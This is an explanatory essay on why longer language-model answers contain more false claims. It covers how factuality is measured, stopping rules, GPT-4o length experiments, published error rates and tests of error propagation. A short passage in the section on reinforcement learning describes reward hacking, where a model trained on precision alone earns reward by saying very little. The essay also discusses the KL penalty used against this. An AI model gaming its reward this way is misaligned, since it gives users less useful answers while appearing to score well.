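# Output length and hallucination in language models: why longer answers contain more errors, and whether models can learn to stop in time

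## How the accuracy and completeness of a long answer are measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns from a huge body of earlier writing. Its false statements sound as fluent as its true ones. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a claim that is false or that the evidence does not support. When a model writes more about a subject, the number of true statements usually rises, but the share of statements that are true usually falls.

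In an invented example, a model is asked for a short biography of Ada Lovelace and replies, "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician. Born in London in 1815, she was the daughter of the poet Lord Byron. In 1843 she published notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. The Royal Society gave her a medal in 1849, and she later taught mathematics at a girls' school in Bath." The first three sentences are true, but the medal and the school are made up. The reply would contain no errors if it stopped after either the first or the third sentence, but stopping after the first would leave out nearly everything a reader wants to know.

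Apart from a hard limit on length, nothing outside the model determines where such an answer ends. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, explains that the vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which ends the answer when it is picked. After "Analytical Engine", the model therefore gives some probability to stopping and some to writing another sentence. These probabilities come from training and don't necessarily reflect whether the model has anything reliable left to add. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) cites earlier work on translation models that stop too soon and on image-describing models that continue after they have covered everything relevant.

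### Checking one claim at a time

Most long answers contain a mistake somewhere, so marking whole answers right or wrong gives little information about their accuracy. Sentences are also too coarse a unit. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. It therefore checks individual claims, or "atomic facts", which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.

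Their procedure is now standard. First, a person or a language model splits the answer into claims, so that the second sentence about Lovelace becomes three: born in London, born in 1815, daughter of Byron. The next step is to search for evidence on each claim. Finally, a judge, again a person or a model, compares each claim with the evidence and marks it supported or not. The answer's precision is the share of its claims marked supported.

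Min and colleagues first did this by hand for biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the evidence, at about $4 a biography. Precision was 42.5% for OpenAI's InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Those systems are long out of date, but the automated version of the method, in which models do the splitting and judging, has lasted. For each of the three systems, its best variant came within two points of the human score, although it was less reliable on individual claims.

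FActScore can count a true claim as an error because it relies on one Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks this as an error because the fact isn't on Flaherty's page. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), introduced by Wei and colleagues in 2024, uses Google Search instead. It also rewrites each claim to make sense alone, replacing "the film" with its name, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. By default it runs five searches per claim, and Zhao and colleagues found that it took 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents per answer.

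The third method, VeriScore, changes how an answer is split into claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that FActScore and SAFE try to check everything, including opinions, advice and figures of speech. One answer in their data compares a plant pigment to a superhero's cape, which a web search can't verify. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning claims about an event or state that an outside source could confirm. It reads each sentence together with its neighbors, so it needs no separate rewriting step, and it checks each claim against up to ten Google results. Human raters who compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE preferred SAFE's only 26 times out of 360. *VeriFastScore* (2025) made the method faster, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure.

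Even good automatic checkers disagree with people on roughly one claim in ten. Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access judge 786 claims. FActScore agreed with the majority of annotators on 70% of the claims, SAFE on 84%, and their own method, BAFE, on 89%. BAFE checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for the claims that fail there. *HalluHard* (2026) reports about 88% agreement for its own, newer judge.

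A bigger worry is that claims labeled "unsupported" may be true. Song and colleagues asked annotators to compare 320 claims with the search results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore counts both inconclusive and contradicted claims as unsupported. One inconclusive claim was that people in Japan encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which may well be true, but no search snippet mentioned both things together. Many of the "hallucinations" in this literature are therefore claims for which the checker found no evidence. If the later claims in an answer are more obscure, part of any measured fall in precision could come from a lack of evidence rather than from falsehood.

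For the same reason, precision figures from different checkers are not comparable. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, reported a precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini on biographies of the 183 people from FActScore. Zhao and colleagues reported over 90% for the larger GPT-4o on the same people. The difference between the models is surely too small to explain this gap, most of which probably comes from the evidence used and how strictly each checker applies it. Comparisons within one study, using one checker, are much safer.

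### Why completeness is harder to measure

Measuring precision requires only the answer and some evidence. Recall is the share of the claims belonging in a complete answer that the answer actually contains. Measuring it also requires a list of those claims, which nobody has for an open question. Min and colleagues left recall for future work, but they show why it matters with a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she became queen after being excluded from the succession. Such an omission, where the answer leaves out a true and relevant claim, does not lower precision.

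Precision alone is also easy to inflate with true claims that are repetitive or irrelevant. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can get a perfect score (*Core*, 2024). In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues removed claims unrelated to the prompt and found that precision dropped by 4 to 15 points for every method that answers at length.

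When there is no list of the facts an answer should contain, one remedy is to build one from documents. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider a definite list practically impossible in general, so they choose a fixed set of background texts and measure what share of the relevant claims in those texts the answer covers. Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents for each question, extract reference facts and weight them by importance. They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but in their results for LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers, three of the six models score higher on recall. With both methods, the recall score depends on the quality of the documents. *LongRecall* (2025) still describes completeness in fully open-ended settings as an unsolved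 problem.

The cheaper remedy, and the common one, is to choose a number. Let n be the number of claims in the answer, S the number of supported claims, and K the number of supported claims wanted. Then:

- precision P = S/n
- recall R = min(S/K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

F1@K, in the last line, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either of them is low. It is zero if no claim has support. The measure was introduced with SAFE and later adopted in VeriScore. The Lovelace answer has seven claims, five of them true, so its precision is 71%. With K = 10, its recall is 50% and its F1@K is 0.59. Removing the two false claims, about the medal and the school, raises the score to 0.67. Keeping only the first sentence gives perfect precision but lowers the score to 0.18, because recall falls to 10%.

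Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that all the tested models produced for a given kind of prompt, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. Adding wordier models to the pool raises K, even though what readers need has not changed. Jafari and colleagues call this approach brittle, and Dejl and colleagues add that it never identifies which facts are missing. The choice of K also affects scores a lot. In the LongFact results that *HalluLens* (2025) quotes, GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 out of 100 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku has the highest precision of the models there, 92.8%, but scores only 73.5 at K = 64 because its answers contain too few claims.

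### Seven claims, three best lengths

A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose a model could make seven claims about a person, with these probabilities of being true: 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.25. Suppose it states them in that order, from most to least likely. The expected number of true claims is the running total of these probabilities, and expected precision is that total divided by the number of claims made. The last three columns show F1@K calculated from these expected values.

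| Claims made | Chance the newest is true | Expected true claims | Expected precision | F1@3 | F1@5 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 98.0% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.93 | 96.5% | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.83 | 94.3% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.63 | 90.8% | **0.95** | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 4.23 | 84.6% | 0.92 | **0.85** | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 4.63 | 77.2% | 0.87 | 0.84 | **0.58** |
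| 7 | 0.25 | 4.88 | 69.7% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Precision falls at every step and the count of true claims rises at every step. The best length is four claims if K is 3, five if K is 5 and six if K is 10. (Expected values are a shortcut. For K = 3, averaging the score over every combination of true and false claims, taken as independent, puts three claims a hair ahead of four.)

Average precision also overstates the accuracy of the late claims. Going from four claims to seven lowers precision from about 91% to 70%, but only 1.25 of the three added claims are expected to be true, a precision of 42%. The precision of the added claims alone is called the marginal precision, and it is a better guide than the average to whether the extra length was worth having.

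### When to stop

Two rules for stopping follow from two ways of keeping score.

When S is below K, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(n + K). Adding a claim with probability p of being true changes the expected score to 2(S + p)/(n + 1 + K). This is higher exactly when p exceeds S/(n + K), which is half the current score. In the table with K = 10, the score after five claims is 0.56, so the threshold is 0.28 and adding the sixth claim, with probability 0.40, raises the expected score. The threshold is then 0.29, so adding the seventh claim, with probability 0.25, would lower the expected score. Once S reaches K, recall cannot rise, and a new claim helps only if its probability of being true exceeds the current precision.

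*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved the general version for programs that sort items into classes. To get the highest possible F1, a program should include an item only if its probability is at least half of that F1. Since F1 never exceeds 1, this threshold never exceeds 0.5. So until an answer reaches the cap on recall, adding any claim that is more likely true than false improves the score.

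As an answer gets worse, even less likely claims can raise its expected score, which is a strange property for a measure of factuality. In tests by Song and colleagues, the small model Gemma-2B averaged 4.6 out of 100 on biographies. Adding any claim with a better than 2.3% chance of being true would raise the expected score of an answer at that level. Lipton and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a classifier that can't tell items apart gets its best expected F1 by including everything. Song and colleagues themselves warn that F1@K favors longer outputs.

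The other way is to penalize errors. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false one loses c points, and an omitted one earns nothing. A claim with probability p of being true then adds p − (1 − p)c points on average, which is positive only if p > c/(1 + c). This threshold depends only on the penalty c, not on the rest of the answer. For the same seven claims, c = 1/4 gives a threshold of 0.2, and all seven should be included. At c = 1 the threshold is 0.5 and five should be included; at c = 3 it is 0.75 and four should be. At c = 9 it is 0.9, so two should be included, and adding the third would leave the average score unchanged.

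*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same arithmetic for test questions. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake and zero for "I don't know". (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The threshold should be in the instructions, the paper argues, because without a stated threshold no single model is best in general, except one that is always right.

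The seven probabilities also do not determine how long the answer should be. Somebody collecting leads to follow up in an archive might want all seven claims, while somebody writing an obituary should stop at two or three. The right length depends on how bad an error is considered to be compared with an omission, and a researcher who picks K is making that judgment too, perhaps without noticing.

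### Turning a score into training

Any of these scores can also be used to train a model through reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Over many prompts, the model shifts toward the kind of answer the rule rewards, including its length.

A reward rule often favors something slightly different from what its designers intended, and training that exploits the difference is called reward hacking. Precision is clearly vulnerable to this. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer whose only claim is correct has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty correct claims and no errors, and is much easier to produce. A model trained on precision alone can therefore raise its reward by saying very little.

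A common safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) subtracts the penalty from the reward and defines it as a chosen weight times the divergence between the model in training and the model it started as. A larger weight keeps the model closer to its old behavior, which leaves it less room both to improve and to hack the reward. Some recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

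## Asking for longer answers: GPT-4o biographies and the LongFact prompts

In 2025 Zhao and colleagues tested how length affects accuracy by asking the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same question several times, changing only the length requested. Earlier evidence was mixed. For example, Min and colleagues had found more errors in the later parts of biographies, while a study of image descriptions had found that longer ones did not contain more hallucination.

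### Five requested lengths

The prompt was "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name for each of 183 people, the same ones as in FActScore. It was "Tell me about" followed by the subject for 140 other subjects from LongFact-Concepts (one part of the LongFact prompts), such as the Hendra virus, the Crab Nebula and the Palace of Versailles. The system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's question, specified a length of around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. GPT-4o always took the most probable next token, so the differences between answers did not come from random sampling.

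Zhao and colleagues scored the answers with BAFE, their checker that tries Wikipedia before Google. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims, and a Llama model compares each claim with Wikipedia. If a claim fails this check, GPT-4o-mini writes a single Google query, and a judge reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. Checking an answer with BAFE costs about a seventh as much as using SAFE and takes a quarter of the time.

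One search per claim worked better than SAFE's five, partly because repeated searches often return the same text. SAFE rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations after its searches kept returning a snippet about "75 wins & 50 nominations".

BAFE disagrees with human annotators on about 11% of claims, which is more than any difference in precision between the lengths. The comparison is therefore sound only if BAFE makes mistakes about equally often in short and long answers, which may not be quite true. The three annotators were unanimous on only 685 of the 786 claims, and they often disagreed about vague ones, such as whether Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt". If longer answers contain more vague claims, which seems likely, some of the measured fall in precision could come from BAFE's mistakes.

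Precision fell with length, both for people and for other subjects. In the biographies, 94.5% of claims had support at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. The share of unsupported claims therefore rose by almost three quarters, from 5.5% to 9.5%. For the other subjects, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

### What the added words contain

Marginal precision, the precision of the added claims alone, can be estimated by assuming that every hundred words contain the same number of claims and that a longer answer keeps everything in the shorter one and adds more. The second hundred words of a biography then have a precision of 2 × 92.2 − 94.5 = 89.9%, and the last 300 words of a 500-word biography have a precision of (5 × 90.5 − 2 × 92.2)/3, or about 89.4%.

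The table shows the same calculation as counts, assuming 20 claims per hundred words. That number is a rough guess, but the last column does not depend on it.

| Words requested | Precision | True claims | False claims | Precision of the added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.5% | 18.9 | 1.1 | – |
| 200 | 92.2% | 36.9 | 3.1 | 89.9% |
| 500 | 90.5% | 90.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

Most of the drop in precision comes early, and nearly nine in ten of the added claims are true. Going from 100 to 500 words multiplies the number of true claims by 4.8 and the number of false claims by 8.6. For the 140 other subjects, the claims in the added 400 words have an estimated precision of 96.6%.

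If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses c points, extra text with 89% precision is worth adding as long as c is below about 8. A lawyer preparing to question a witness might set c higher than that, but most people asking a chatbot about an actor probably would not. However, this scoring treats every true claim as equally worth reading, and the eightieth fact about an actor is rarely as useful as the first.

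Both assumptions are shaky, and the estimates are rough. A half-point error in the 200-word average would move the figure for the second hundred words by a full point. Longer answers can also change claims that appear in shorter ones. Zhao and colleagues print two of GPT-4o's biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. In the 100-word version, he is chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In the 200-word version, GPT-4o wrongly dates the appointment to 2009. They present this as an example of unreliable added detail, but the shorter answer already included the date and had it right. If this happens often, the calculation counts errors in the old material against the new, and the added claims are more than 89% accurate.

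### Do early errors cause later ones?

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the fall on biographies. One was error propagation, the idea that a false claim might lead to more false claims because the model predicts later text from what it has already written.

If so, errors should cluster. The researchers turned each biography into a row of digits, 0 for a supported claim and 1 for an unsupported one, and calculated its autocorrelation, which measures how well the digit at one position predicts the digit k positions later:

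r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

x_t is the digit at position t, and x̄ is the average of the row. The top sum runs over all pairs of claims k positions apart, and the bottom sum runs over all claims. If errors occur at random, r_k is close to 0 for every k above 0.

The average was about 0.1 for neighboring claims (k = 1) and close to zero for claims further apart. For neighboring claims, GPT-3.5 Turbo had about the same value, and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B had 0.18.

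Zhao and colleagues call this effect weak, but it is not so small when expressed as a risk. If 9% of claims are false overall, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim is false about 18% of the time when the previous claim is false, compared with 8% when the previous claim is true. But neighboring claims usually come from the same sentence and concern the same film or job, so a model that knows little about the film will get several of them wrong together, without any one error causing the next.

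The near-zero correlations at longer distances also do not rule out a slow build-up of errors. If the error rate were 5.5% in the first half of a biography and 10.5% in the second, about the size of the change in the table above, the correlation between two claims in the same half would be under 0.01. That is probably too small to distinguish from zero in data like these.

As a stronger test, the researchers used a model to falsify the first sentence of each biography, then let GPT-4o continue from either the original or the falsified version. In their example, Harrison Ford's birth date changes from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

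| Precision of | Original opening | Falsified opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The second sentence was half a point worse after a false opening, but the rest of the biography was slightly better overall. One possible reason for this odd result is that the false openings led to slightly shorter biographies, with an average of 58.6 further claims instead of 60.4. In a biography of Mike Trivisonno, a radio host in Cleveland, the planted error moved him to Cincinnati. GPT-4o put him back at a Cleveland station in the next sentence. It also left out his birth date, which was wrong in the original version.

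The Trivisonno example also points to a limit of the test. GPT-4o could recover because it had evidently learned the right city. A model's own errors tend to occur where it has learned little, so it has no correct fact to return to. The planted errors were also mild, since most claims in the falsified sentences were still true. The result is good evidence that one wrong detail in the opening does not spoil the rest of a biography, but weaker evidence about errors in general. Errors propagated more strongly in the SALT experiments, which used tasks with a single correct output.

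### Does a long text do harm by itself?

Every new token depends on all the text before it, so a model might make more errors after a long text than after a short one, even if that text is accurate. To separate this effect from the choice of facts, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered early life or personal life and varied from 100 to 500 words. The second covered the person's career and was always 200 words long, and they scored only the claims in this section.

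Precision in the career section barely changed with the length of the section before it. It was 92.50% after an early-life section of 100 words and 92.26% after one of about 400. When a personal-life section came first, precision was 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after about 450.

A few hundred words is very little for a model of this kind, so the result may not hold for answers of several thousand words. But it seems convincing within the range where precision had fallen, and it is better evidence against error propagation than the autocorrelations are. In another of the study's experiments, 400-word answers about early life or personal life had a precision of 82.49%. At 20 claims per hundred words, that is around 14 false claims in each answer. So the longer opening sections very likely contained many errors that GPT-4o had made itself, yet the career sections after them were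 no worse.

### Running out of reliable facts

Zhao and colleagues favor facts exhaustion as the explanation, meaning that GPT-4o uses its most reliable knowledge first and has to draw on less certain knowledge for a longer answer. They tested this by comparing 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics.

For the pair "early life" and "career", one prompt asked for 400 words on early life and another for 400 words on career. Two more prompts asked for 200 words on each topic, one with early life first and the other with career first. The researchers pooled the claims from the two single-topic answers and compared them with those pooled from the two mixed answers. Both pools cover the same topics in equal amounts, and every answer is about 400 words long, but GPT-4o had to go deeper into each topic in the single-topic answers.

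The mixed answers were more accurate for all three pairs of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 points. Precision was 88.27% instead of 86.02% for early life and career, and 85.35% instead of 82.49% for early life and personal life. If the first half of a 400-word answer is as accurate as a 200-word section on the same topic, the second half is 4.5 to 5.7 points less accurate than the first.

Both pools contain equal amounts of material on careers and early life, so easier topics can't explain the gap. This balance matters because career facts are easier for GPT-4o than facts about childhood. From the figures above, a 200-word section has a precision of about 92% on a career and only about 84% on early life.

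Within a topic, it is less clear why later claims are supported less often. GPT-4o may have used up what it reliably knew, which is the hypothesis. Or too little may have been written about these people. For many of them, 400 words about their early life is probably more than any source contains, so even a model with perfect knowledge would have to invent or pad. Or the later claims may be true, but too vague or obscure for BAFE to find support.

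In the study's example, the extra text in the longer answer looks a lot like padding. In a 200-word section on the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan, GPT-4o writes that he grew up in Southern California. In the 400-word version, it describes Southern California as a "vibrant and culturally rich environment" that brought him into contact with the entertainment industry "from a young age".

Zhao and colleagues suggest supplying the model with deeper knowledge, for example by retrieving documents. That would help if GPT-4o ran out of facts it knew, but if no more facts about the subject were on record, the only remedy is for the model to stop writing.

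The results for different lengths also don't fit well with a strict version of the hypothesis. If GPT-4o stated facts in order from most to least certain, marginal precision should keep falling as biographies get longer. Instead, the estimates drop once, from 94.5% to about 90%, and then hardly change between 200 and 500 words. The biographies with unaltered openings show a similar pattern, with precision of 97.08% in the first sentence, 92.01% in the second and 90.79% over everything after the first. Apparently GPT-4o opens a biography with a few very safe facts, such as the person's profession and birth date, and then has enough fairly reliable ones to fill at least 500 words. That may be because it can change topics in an ordinary biography when it runs short of facts about one, but can't when the prompt asks only about early life.

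A change of topics could also explain part of the original drop in precision. If longer biographies devote a larger share of their text to childhood and family, where GPT-4o is less accurate, precision would fall even if GPT-4o had not run out of facts it knew about any topic. The experiment shows that writing more about one topic lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in ordinary biographies this explains.

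Zhao and colleagues list other limits themselves. They varied length on only one model, GPT-4o, partly because it follows length instructions well. They could not look inside it, so they had to infer what it "knows" from what it writes. A more direct test would ask the model about each claim separately and check whether it is less sure of those that appear only in the longer answers. The prompts also set the length. An instruction to write 500 words keeps a model writing whether or not it has enough material, and the loss of accuracy might be smaller when the model would have written 500 words anyway.

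### What the longer answers gain

In 2024, Wei and colleagues, who also created the LongFact prompts, had already seen precision decline in longer outputs. Their recall is S/K, capped at 100%, so longer answers almost automatically have higher recall. With K = 64 and the rough counts in the table of biographies, recall is 30% at 100 words and 58% at 200, and it reaches 100% well before 500.

Jafari and colleagues measure recall in a way that accounts for whether a reader needs those extra claims. A language model gives each of their reference facts two ratings from 1 to 5, one for relevance (how directly it answers the question) and one for salience (how central it is to the subject). They rescale each rating to run from 0 to 1 and add the two, with adjustable weights, to get the fact's importance. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the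 total importance of all the reference facts.

Suppose, with both weights set to 1, that there are four reference facts about Ada Lovelace:

- her notes on the Analytical Engine, rated 5 and 5, with an importance of 2
- her father, Lord Byron, rated 4 and 4, with an importance of 1.5
- her lessons with the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, rated 3 and 2, with an importance of 0.75
- her three children, rated 2 and 2, with an importance of 0.5

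An answer that mentions only the notes and her father has a plain recall of 50% and a weighted recall of 3.5/4.75, or 74%.

In the tests by Jafari and colleagues, models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. This suggests that longer answers mostly add less important facts, and that plain recall overstates how much the extra length helps a reader.

They also looked for the trade-off between precision and recall across six models. These are the results on 200 LongFact prompts, ordered by how much each model wrote. The reference lists averaged 7.4 facts.

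| Model | Claims per reference fact | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.6 | 35.5% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 | 36.5% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6% | 44.4% |

On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest answers, with about 60 claims each, and had the highest recall and the lowest precision. The other five models made between 30 and 40 claims per answer and showed no such trade-off between recall and precision. GPT-4o-mini had the best precision and the second-best recall. Jafari and colleagues also see the trade-off in Gemini's long answers to other kinds of prompt, but their figures show it clearly only on LongFact. On biographies, Gemini had both the highest recall and the highest precision.

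None of this contradicts the GPT-4o results. The six models differ in what they know as well as in how much they write, and differences in knowledge can easily hide a length effect of a few points, so comparing models is a poor way to measure that effect. The comparison does show that a longer answer is not necessarily more complete. Qwen2.5-7B made slightly more claims than GPT-4o-mini but covered fewer of the reference facts.

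### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Length also matters when AI companies publish error rates for their models, because there are two common ways to count errors. The per-claim error rate is the share of all claims that are false, or 1 minus precision. The per-answer error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim.

Suppose each claim has probability e of being false, independently of the others. An answer with n claims then contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. With e = 2%, that is 18% for an answer of 10 claims, 33% for 20 claims and 64% for 50. A model that halves its per-claim error rate while doubling the length of its answers has practically the same per-answer error rate as before.

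Real errors cluster in answers about obscure subjects, so more answers are free of errors than the formula, which assumes errors are independent, predicts. Still, adding a claim to an answer can never lower the chance that the answer contains an error.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in April, describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per answer.

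By the formula, a modest increase in length is enough to offset most of the improvement. Suppose an older model makes 10 claims per answer and 10% of them are false, so about 65% of its answers contain an error. If the 23% means 23% fewer errors per claim, a newer model would have an error rate of 7.7%. About 55% of its answers would contain an error at the same length, but about 63% would if it made 12 or 13 claims per answer.

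OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, gives actual values for four older models. Its per-answer column counts only major errors.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
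| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The reasoning model o3 was very slightly more accurate than GPT-4o per claim but slightly less accurate per answer, and it made about one more correct claim in each answer. These small differences are in the direction we would expect from longer answers. The definition of an error can matter even more. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers from GPT-5's thinking version would contain at least one false claim, but only 4.8% contained a major one.

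OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to ChatGPT, measures both rates on three sets of prompts: ordinary questions that call for many facts, conversations with errors that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access grades the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were about 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. OpenAI chose hard prompts, so the rates do not describe everyday use.

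OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) no longer reports the per-claim rate. It gives the per-answer rate on flagged conversations and how often the model repeats the error that the user flagged. Astra does substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. A model could improve its per-answer rate by writing less, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement here, since the two models' answers average 1,760 and 1,764 characters on HealthBench, a test of health questions.

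Which rate is more useful depends on what the reader does with the answer. A reader who will act on all of it, such as a patient reading a list of drug interactions, needs the per-answer rate, while one who wants only a single date from it needs the per-claim rate. Neither rate accounts for facts the answer leaves out.

Scores that reward completeness, by contrast, can favor longer answers. HealthBench awards points for meeting a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore subtracts about 3 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers at the same rate. This adjustment moved GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, from the highest raw score among five GPT-5 models, 64.2, to the lowest adjusted score, 50.9.

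## Whether early errors cause later ones: tests with a single correct output

A false opening sentence did almost no harm to the rest of GPT-4o's biographies, but each biography contained only one planted error, and an imperfect checker scored the results. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids both problems by giving models long tasks with exactly one correct output. On the task used to test causation, early errors did cause later ones.

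### Six tasks that need no judge

Their test set, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), has six main tasks:

- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another
- working out what a short Python program will output
- deducing from logical formulas which variables are true and which are false
- listing, in order, every word of one kind in a passage, such as colors
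- writing the complement of a DNA sequence, in which A and T swap places and so do C and G

A program generates the problems and computes the answers. Amit and colleagues gave 1,748 problems to more than 50 models, from very small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The DNA task was among the hardest, although its rule fits on one line. Average precision on it was 38%, about the same as on logic and far below the 68% on code.

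Each answer consists of units, such as one entry of a matrix or one letter of a DNA sequence. A unit is correct only if it exactly matches the unit in the same position of the right answer. If a matrix entry should be 135, both 13 and −135 are wrong. Graders don't have to split the answer into claims, search for evidence or judge whether it is sufficient, and a unit can't be true but unsupported.

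Exact matching can undercount correct units, because one skipped unit puts everything after it in the wrong place. The complement of ATGCCA is TACGGT. A model that skips the second letter writes TCGGT, and only two of its five letters match, even though it converted all five correctly. When Amit and colleagues aligned each output with the correct answer before scoring, to allow for skips, precision rose across the tasks, especially on logic. They kept the strict rule for their main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is often as bad as a wrong number.

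### Errors follow errors

Models were more accurate early in an answer than late in it. They were also less accurate when more of their earlier output was wrong. If all the earlier units were correct, the next one usually was too, but if 15% were wrong, the next was correct only about half the time. The pattern was weaker for code and stronger for Kronecker products. It was similar in models trained to reason before answering and in other models.

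This doesn't show that early errors cause later ones, because a weak model or a hard problem can produce mistakes from start to finish. But such differences can't explain the whole pattern. If every answer had its own fixed error rate, an answer with 15% errors so far would continue at roughly 15%, not 50%, so the error rate must rise within the answer.

Early errors could cause later ones, or later units could be harder regardless of what came before them. A single skip could also produce the pattern. If a model skips the 18th letter of a DNA sequence, up to three of its first 20 letters (15%) will be marked wrong, and so will about three quarters of the rest, because every letter after the skip is one place early and matches only by chance.

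### Changing the errors by hand

To separate these explanations, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own answers on the DNA task. The task suits this because each correct letter depends only on the input, so changing earlier letters of the answer never changes the correct next letter, but in the logic task one deduction can depend on another.

The researchers took 4,910 partial answers and made about nine altered versions of each. In some versions they replaced correct letters with random wrong ones (corruption), and in others they replaced wrong letters with correct ones (repair). The model then wrote the next letter after each altered version, and the researchers compared it with the letter the model had written after the unaltered text. Every comparison involves the same model, problem and position, so weak models and hard problems can't account for the difference. Each edit replaces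 one letter with one letter, so the edits don't introduce skips.

The table shows how the chance of a correct next letter changed. Each row holds the other measure constant.

| Share of correct letters in | Change per 10-point rise in the share | Average effect of corruption | Average effect of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer so far | +3.7 points | −21.4 points | +8.3 points |
| The last ten letters | +1.9 points | −16.4 points | +2.5 points |

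The correctness of the whole answer so far therefore matters about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. This is easy to misread, because ten percent of the whole answer is usually many more letters than ten percent of the last ten. Take an answer that has reached 60 letters. One wrong letter near its start lowers the share of correct letters by 1.7 points and costs the next letter about 0.6 points of accuracy. A wrong letter among the last ten costs another 1.9 points on top of that. A single recent error is thus about four times as harmful as an old one, and the old errors matter more in total because there are more of them. (This treats the effects as straight lines, while the fitted curves bend.)

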